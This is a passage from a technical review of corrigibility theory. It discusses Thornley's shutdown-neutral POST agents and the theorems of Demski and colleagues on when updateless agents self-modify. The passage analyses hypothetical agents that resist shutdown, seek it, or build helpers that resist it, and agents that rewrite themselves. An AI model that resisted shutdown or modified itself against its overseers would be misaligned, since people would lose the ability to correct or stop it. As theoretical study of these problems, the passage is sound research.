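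Thornley notes that resistance might not always be costly in the sense his proof requires. If an AI resists and is still running later, this may be evidence that it is powerful and can make many more paperclips. Suppose that resisting yields 0 paperclips after one step and 10 after two, while allowing shutdown yields 1 and 3. The agent scores resisting at 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown at 1 + 3 = 4, so it resists. Thornley expects such cases to be rare, and points out that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, a feeble attempt yields 11 paperclips if the agent survives, so the agent prefers it, although it raises the chance of surviving only from 10% to 10.01%.

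The coin example that raised a problem for utility indifference may raise a similar one here. Suppose the agent gets 10 at the second step if the coin lands heads, nothing if it lands tails, and nothing if it stops after the first step. If it builds an arm that shuts it down on tails, it will reach the second step only on heads. Its score for that length then rises from 5 to 10, while its score for the shorter length stays at 0. By Thornley's formula, the agent would build the arm if it lost little enough by doing so. He argues that seeking shutdown, like resisting it, nearly always involves some loss for the agent, but here the loss is smaller than the apparent gain.

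A POST agent might also prevent its shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the button. Thornley would guard against this by providing several ways to shut the agent down. The agent might also build helpers that resist shutdown. Thornley thinks it would usually copy itself, since copying is easy, and its copies would be neutral too. To build a capable helper with different preferences, it would have to solve an alignment problem. This makes dangerous successors less likely, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid them if they are useful. Thornley aims only for agents that allow shutdown, not for the other properties Soares and colleagues wanted in a corrigible agent.

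### When an updateless agent leaves itself unchanged

An agent's decision theory can also give it a reason to change itself. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast, a CDT agent would gain by rewriting itself to take one box. Demski and colleagues say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them over time. They ask when the properties of a UDT agent tile.

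An agent that chooses its whole policy at once, as in UDT1.1, selects the best response to every observation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself, as long as rewriting affects its utility only through its later actions. They find this unsatisfying because a realistic agent cannot work out all its future choices in advance and has to trust later versions of itself without knowing exactly what they will do.

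Dai's original version of UDT chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can leave the agent with a reason to modify itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, telling it whether this is the first or second request but erasing its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to the other choice being red, its expected payoff is $5q for red and $10(1 − q) for green, so it chooses red if q is more than 2/3. It could then gain by rewriting itself to choose green both times.

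Demski and colleagues also prove that the original version has no strict preference for self-modification if it never faces coordination problems of this kind. That nearly assumes the conclusion, so they offer another theorem in which the agent reasons about its own decision rule. This theorem assumes that each modification can change the response to only one observation, and that the agent estimates the value of its future choices as accurately as if it knew what they were. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

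These theorems also apply to successors if building one amounts to fixing how the agent will respond to later observations. They allow utilities to be about end states, histories or anything else, but assume that the agent judges its earlier and later choices by the same utility function and the same initial probabilities, and that its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. The last assumption rules out cases where a rich person pays $1 million to any AI that rewrites its code, and preferences such as "that I never rewrite myself". Byrnes once suggested ranking histories partly by what an AI is trying to do, which would also violate this assumption if two AIs with different aims behaved alike.

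A preference that people stay in control throughout can meet the assumption, as long as control depends on what the AI does and not on how it thinks. An updateless agent with that preference would then have no reason to drop it. But the theorems apply equally to an agent that cares only about paperclips, which would have no reason to start caring about human control.
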